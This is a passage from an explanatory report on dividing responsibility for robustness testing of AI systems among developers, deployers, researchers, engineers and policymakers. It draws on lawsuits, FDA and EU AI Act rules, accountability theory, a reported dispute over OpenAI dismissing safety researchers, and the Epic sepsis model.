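Lawsuits have so far done little to clarify how much testing a developer must do. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in a Florida federal court in October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had released a dangerous design to children without adequate safeguards. Her claims are mainly about design and warnings, but they come close to a complaint about inadequate testing, since a company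 has to test safeguards to know whether they work.

In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or that the company had tested it badly. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide the case.

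Several American states sued OpenAI in 2026. The states have to prove their allegations, and the lawsuits alone do not show that OpenAI tested too little. To win a negligence claim based on inadequate testing, a plaintiff would need to identify a test that a careful company would have run and show that running it would probably have prevented the harm. Internal test records would be the best evidence, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways an outsider can get them.

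### Makers of medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Its rules apply to software only if the software meets the legal definition of a device. An AI device can qualify as equivalent to an existing device without AI if, among other things, it has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The manufacturer has to show this equivalence, which is easier than proving from scratch that the device works.

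The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on the whole life of an AI device, including performance validation, monitoring in use and cybersecurity. The FDA suggests that manufacturers collect evidence on whether a device benefits patients similarly across race, ethnicity, sex and age. It plans to base how much testing it recommends on the device's risk.

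This guidance is not yet final. The FDA put it on the lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that the agency had made finishing it a top priority for the following 12 months. Even the final version will not be binding. According to the draft, "should" in FDA guidance means recommended, not required, and manufacturers may take another approach if it satisfies the law. A manufacturer that ignored the advice would still have to persuade the FDA's reviewers, and might later have to explain its choice to a jury.

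The agency's head of devices, Michelle Tarver, discussed the planned guidance at a conference in April 2026. MedTech Dive reported at the time that manufacturers have to train AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients. Meeting this requirement would not remove the need for a local test, since a dataset can represent American patients in general and still differ greatly from the patients of one rural hospital.

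A manufacturer generally needs to submit a further application to change a device that went through the FDA's strictest kind of review. Under a predetermined change control plan, it can instead agree on certain changes with the FDA in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, such a plan includes performance requirements, and the device must remain safe and effective. The FDA published its final recommendations on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. These plans suit machine learning well because the manufacturer can improve a model without a new application each time but has to decide beforehand what the new version must achieve.

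Regulation of medical devices that use generative AI remains unsettled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The law firm Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* stresses that the agency's discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The paper therefore does not yet set rules for robustness testing, such as how many times a manufacturer should put the same question to a medical chatbot.

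### Duties and dates

| Actor | Duty | Legal source | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a stand-alone high-risk system, EU | Assess risks, test before release against preset thresholds, run a quality system, monitor use | AI Act, Articles 9, 15, 17 and 72 | 2 December 2027 |
| Developer of high-risk AI built into a product, EU | The same, though equivalent product rules may replace some requirements | AI Act, same articles | 2 August 2028 |
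| Deployer of a high-risk system, EU | Follow instructions, oversee and monitor the system, check input data it controls, keep logs | AI Act, Article 26 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as for the developer |
| Original developer of a system that someone else makes high-risk, EU | Share documentation and known failures, give access for testing, unless it has ruled out high-risk use | AI Act, Article 25 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
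| Developer or deployer of an older high-risk system for public authorities, EU | Bring the system into line with the Act | AI Act, Article 111 | 2 August 2030 |
| Manufacturer of software, EU | Compensate people for injury and certain other damage from defects | Directive (EU) 2024/2853 | Products reaching the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Developer or deployer, US | Take the care the law expects, or pay for resulting injuries | State negligence law | Already applies |
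| Manufacturer of an AI medical device, US | Meet the FDA's requirements for the type of device; validation and monitoring advice is not binding | Federal device law and FDA guidance | Law already applies; lifecycle guidance still a draft in October 2026 |

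## How responsibility is shared among researchers, practitioners and policymakers

Most laws on testing address one kind of organisation at a time, but several groups usually contribute to a failure. Before the 2017 arrest over a Facebook translation error, researchers invented the translation method, Facebook's engineers trained and released the system, and police officers acted on its output without asking an Arabic speaker. Each group could argue that one of the others should have caught the mistake.

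### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson thought that blaming whoever is in charge, or everyone together, distorts the idea of responsibility. He proposed asking instead what each person caused and whether they could have acted differently.

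In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to a result. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updates the argument for machine learning. One group may define the task and collect the data, while others choose the type of model, train it, compare versions and monitor the result. They may also start from a model that another company trained, which many other people helped to build. If the finished system harms someone, the cause could lie at any of these stages.

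Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem. *No One to Blame* (2026) is more pessimistic and lists nine kinds of conditions that make accountability for AI impossible. In one, so many roles and teams share responsibility that nobody is answerable. Test records would partly solve this problem, because if every team recorded what it had tested and what it had left out, an investigator could at least see which checks nobody had made.

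People in large organisations often say that if they hadn't done something, somebody else would have. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that if this excuses one person, it excuses every possible replacement, so nobody is responsible. Ignorance is a better excuse, unless it is deliberate or negligent. A manager who sets a release date that leaves no time for testing can be at fault without knowing which test the team will skip.

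Still, the harm may be far greater than any one person's fault. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint people to find weaknesses in how the organisation works and get them corrected. If these people neglect the job, it will be clear whom to blame. They need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation. Embedded evaluators at AI companies face the same difficulty.

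### Blame for the nearest operator

If responsibility is unclear, blame may fall on whoever was operating the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because taking the blame protects the technology's reputation.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. Investigators later reported that the software did not recognise the woman as a pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

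Elish finds the same pattern in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water in a crucial tank, and the indirect reading was wrong.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. By the time these became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Elish chose these cases to explain the idea, so they don't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. Sometimes operators deserve the blame, as the Israeli police did.

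A hospital can easily put its nurses in the safety driver's position. If 87 of every 100 sepsis alerts are false, nurses will learn to dismiss them. A nurse who then dismisses a correct alert may take the blame, even though someone else set the alert threshold.

### Four rules for assigning a duty

A duty to test could go to whoever controls the system, whoever knows most about the risk, whoever benefits, or whoever has the means to test. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would consider each party's control, knowledge, capacity to prevent harm and contribution to the risk. Cooper and colleagues note that civil law often takes account of who benefited.

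The rules can assign responsibility to different people. Suppose a retired programmer publishes a free tool that corrects spelling. A startup combines it with a large company's language model to build an essay scorer, which a school buys. The spelling tool turns some dialect words into unrelated ones, so dialect speakers lose marks.

| | Control | Knowledge | Benefit | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
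| Programmer | Can repair the spelling tool | Knows the tool but not who uses it | None | Spare time |
| Model company | Can change the model but not the tool | May not know the scorer exists | Fees from the startup | Thousands of staff |
| Startup | Can remove the tool | Knows how the parts fit together | Revenue from the scorer | A few engineers |
| School | Can ignore the marks | Knows how its students write | Less marking for teachers | Almost none |

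If responsibility depended on capacity alone, the model company would have to run the test even though its model was not at fault. This rule would also penalise competence, because a hospital that hired data scientists would take on duties that a hospital without them would not have. A rule based on knowledge alone would reward organisations that avoid finding things out, unless it also covered what they could have learned with reasonable effort. Under a rule based on control, a supplier may try to avoid responsibility by giving up control only on paper, for example by forbidding risky uses that it knows its customers will try.

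Benefit is the weakest basis for deciding who should run a test, but a reasonable one for deciding who should pay for it. Patients benefit more than anyone from a good diagnostic model, but nobody expects them to validate it. The programmer earns nothing from the spelling tool, so it would be unfair to charge them for a dialect study.

The rules conflict less if each one is applied to a different part of the duty. Control can be used to decide who must act on a fault, since nobody can be obliged to make a repair they are unable to make. Knowledge helps in deciding who should design which test, and capacity in deciding who needs help with it. In the example, the startup should run the dialect test, the school should supply or describe typical essays, and the startup should pay for the work out of its revenue. The programmer need only describe honestly what the tool does.

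### What studies of AI supply chains found

This division of work requires people to know who else is involved. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) argues that several organisations often produce an outcome together while each sees only a small part of the chain. The paper calls the limit of what an organisation can see its "accountability horizon".

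*Position is Power* (2025) applies this idea to system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give a language model. Each company in a chain can add its own prompt without seeing the others. A model supplier might tell the model to favour formal English, while a startup using the model tells it to ignore dialect. Testing either instruction alone would not show how the model behaves when it receives both.

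Engineers may also assume that testing is someone else's job. In a 2023 study, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers. Many did not think the questions in responsible AI guidelines were theirs to answer, and some left the work to people earlier or later in the supply chain. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers wanted to prevent harm but ultimately put the main responsibility on users. One who worked on healthcare AI felt more personally responsible because some users' wellbeing depended directly on the product. Interviews like these can show how engineers think, but not how many skip a test for this reason.

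An engineer who wants to warn the next company in the supply chain may not know which company that is. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have done relatively little to document which organisations depend on which. NTIA wants developers to tell deployers what a system is for, and deployers to report back on how they changed it and what effects it had. The school could then tell the startup about the dialect errors, and the startup could tell the programmer, who might otherwise never hear of them.

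### Researchers

A researcher might object that basic research is too far removed from use to create any duty. Someone who proves a theorem about small changes to images can't know which clinics will later use the method, and a duty to foresee every use would prevent a lot of valuable work.

This is a good reason not to make researchers test other people's products, but it doesn't excuse careless claims, because researchers control what their own papers say. Readers who trusted the 18 defences that later failed were misled whether or not any product used those defences. Research can also reach users within months, as one of Facebook's translation designs did.

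Researchers should make their claims about robustness as specific as developers' claims, and should also report how hard they searched for failures. For example, a paper could report that random typos in 5 percent of characters lowered accuracy by three points, and that nobody had tested dialect spelling. Reporting this takes almost no effort, so it is reasonable to expect it even of a doctoral student.

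Researchers have more responsibility when they invite others to rely on their work. If they publish a benchmark for comparing products, they should say whose inputs it represents and use real inputs where they can. If they release a model for others to build on, they should also release tests that a small team can run. Maintaining those tests takes money that a student may not have, so funders and universities share this responsibility.

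When researchers build better tests, developers may become more responsible for the errors they miss. Cooper and colleagues observe that programmers can excuse an error as an inevitable "bug", but that new tools can make such errors avoidable. For example, once anyone can test a model on common typos in fifteen minutes, a developer can no longer plausibly blame bad luck for missing a weakness to them.

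### Engineers and managers

The 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, asks members to evaluate computer systems and their risks thoroughly and to take "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's risks, the code says members should reassess it often during use or not deploy it. They should also report signs of danger after assessing the situation carefully, and may have to go outside their organisation if its leaders do nothing.

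The code of the engineering body IEEE requires members to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public and to make honest, realistic claims based on the data. A joint code for software engineers from the late 1990s addresses testing more directly. Under it, engineers should ensure that the software they work on is adequately tested, and managers must not punish anyone for raising ethical concerns about a project.

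None of these codes sets a failure rate or prescribes a robustness test. An engineer can build machine learning systems without joining either body, and neither body can punish a member much more severely than by expelling them. An engineer can therefore cite the codes to justify asking for a test, but they are less useful to a patient who wants to make someone run one.

An employee's responsibility depends on what that employee can do. Thompson thinks that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that somebody else set their options. They remain responsible for choosing among those options. Suppose an engineer has two days before an essay scorer's release, and the manager refuses to delay it. The engineer can't test 30,000 essays in that time, so isn't obliged to. But the engineer can run a short typo test, send the manager a list of everything nobody has tested, and refuse to sign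 a statement that the scorer is robust. The manager, who could have delayed the release, is responsible for the missing 30,000-essay test.

It helps to settle who is responsible for robustness testing before a deadline approaches. *What's my role?* (2024) proposes a way to map responsibilities in safety-critical AI, and supports an earlier argument that organisations should assign them while developing a system. The assurance framework of Kim and colleagues starts with a similar responsibility matrix. Neither would help much if it made a junior engineer responsible for a test but gave someone else control of the budget.

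An engineer with no time to test can still disclose the gap, but may fear losing the job for it.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026 three safety researchers publicly disputed OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

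Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its rules on handling information. The company did not publish details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

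The researchers gave a different account in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

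The three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations since the launch of GPT-4, and METR helped evaluate GPT-5.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both sides could be partly right about Korbak, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, the dispute may discourage other employees from answering an evaluator's questions. A company could reduce this problem by telling its liaison staff in writing what they may share, and by having someone outside their chain of command review any dismissal connected with that work. These steps would protect confidential information as well as honest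 employees.

OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee that advises its board. A month before the dispute, a Senate letter (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026) asked when the committee learned of the breaches and what part it played in the work with independent auditors. Thompson's overseers would need a clear answer to the question about auditors before an incident.

### Policymakers

Policymakers can require organisations to test, but many of their rules do not specify the methods. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found this to be true of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul. The EU's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts disagree on what those are. Jackson and colleagues are concerned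 with catastrophic risks, but a developer of medical software has a similar problem when rules use the word "appropriate".

A regulator may reasonably let experts choose the test. It has less reason to let the company that profits from the system set the acceptable failure rate alone, because that rate affects people who have no say in the company's decisions. The regulator could set maximum rates for a few dangerous types of failure and require developers to publish and defend their own thresholds for the rest.

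Public money can help organisations that have a duty to test their systems but little capacity to do so. If 500 independent hospitals each needed 60 hours of expert help at $100 an hour, the total cost would be $3 million. Without such help, small hospitals might respond to a rule requiring local validation by filling in a form without doing the tests.

People who report problems also need protection. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, protects certain employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, and a weakness in reading dialect would hardly count as catastrophic. Senator Schatz's office asked OpenAI in a letter whether it followed the strict rules against retaliation that it sets for its suppliers. A law could extend such rules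 to employees who give accurate test results to an authorised evaluator, without protecting those who publish trade secrets.

Policymakers can also require reports of failures, so that when one hospital discovers a problem, the others learn about it. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, the FDA restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment after the Therac-25 accidents.

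### Who owed what for the sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model shows how the four rules work when several parties could have prevented a failure. Epic controlled the model's design and knew it had used billing codes and antibiotic orders. Each hospital controlled whether to use the model and knew its own patients. Epic earned money from its software, and the hospitals hoped for better care. Epic and the large university hospitals had the most capacity to test.

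| Party | What it owed | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | Test at several different hospitals using only predictions made before treatment, explain its definition of sepsis, and warn customers about weaknesses | Control and knowledge of the design |
| Each hospital | Run the model silently, choose a threshold, and stop using the model if it did badly | Control of its use |
| Large hospitals | Share their methods and results with smaller ones | Capacity |
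| Doctors and nurses | Use their own judgment, and report missed cases and excessive alarms | Knowledge from daily use |
| Outside researchers | Report their methods and limits accurately | Control of their own claims |
| Policymakers | Give outsiders access to the developer's figures and help small hospitals to test | Power to make rules and fund testing |

The rules conflict most in the case of a small hospital, which controlled whether to switch the model on but may have had nobody able to evaluate it. The hospital has a duty because it made that decision, but the duty is lighter if it lacked the capacity to evaluate the model. It could have asked Epic for results from similar hospitals, paid for a shared evaluation, or waited, but it could not reasonably have carried out a study like Michigan's.

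Each party's responsibilities also changed over time. Before 2021, a hospital without its own data scientists might have had little reason to doubt Epic's figures. After the Michigan study, anyone responsible for the model could have learned of its weakness from a news article. Hospitals still using the original model in 2025 needed a good reason, such as local results showing that it worked for them. Epic had a stronger duty than before to tell its customers about the outside findings and help them move to the new version.

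### Divided or overlapping duties

Courts can divide the cost of an injury into shares that add up to 100 percent, as Learned Hand's court did in the barge case. Duties to test don't have to add up this way. If a good test by either Epic or the hospital would have prevented an injury, and neither ran one, then neither is excused by the fact that the other could also have prevented it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* likewise proposes holding suppliers responsible without reducing the responsibility of the organisation that uses the system.

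Overlap can catch more faults, but only if the parties keep trying. If one careful tester has a 60 percent chance of finding a fault, three independent testers who are equally careful have a chance of

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94.

If each relies on the other two and its own chance drops to 25 percent, the combined chance is

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58,

which is slightly worse than one careful tester, and three organisations have paid for it. The result would be worse still if all three ran the same test and missed the same faults.

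Each test therefore needs one named owner, even when several organisations share the wider responsibility. Epic should own the test across hospitals, and each hospital should own its silent run. Repeating a typo test at every hospital would waste money if the software is identical everywhere. But each hospital should still ask for the records of Epic's test and check a small sample, because its patients will suffer if Epic tested badly.

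Strictly dividing duties between organisations would leave the interaction between their parts of the system untested. Epic might test the model without muting repeated alerts, while the hospital tests only whether the muting software works. Neither test would reveal that muting hides correct alerts. The hospital should be responsible for testing the combined system because it chooses the settings, and Epic should supply the past scores and technical help needed for the test.
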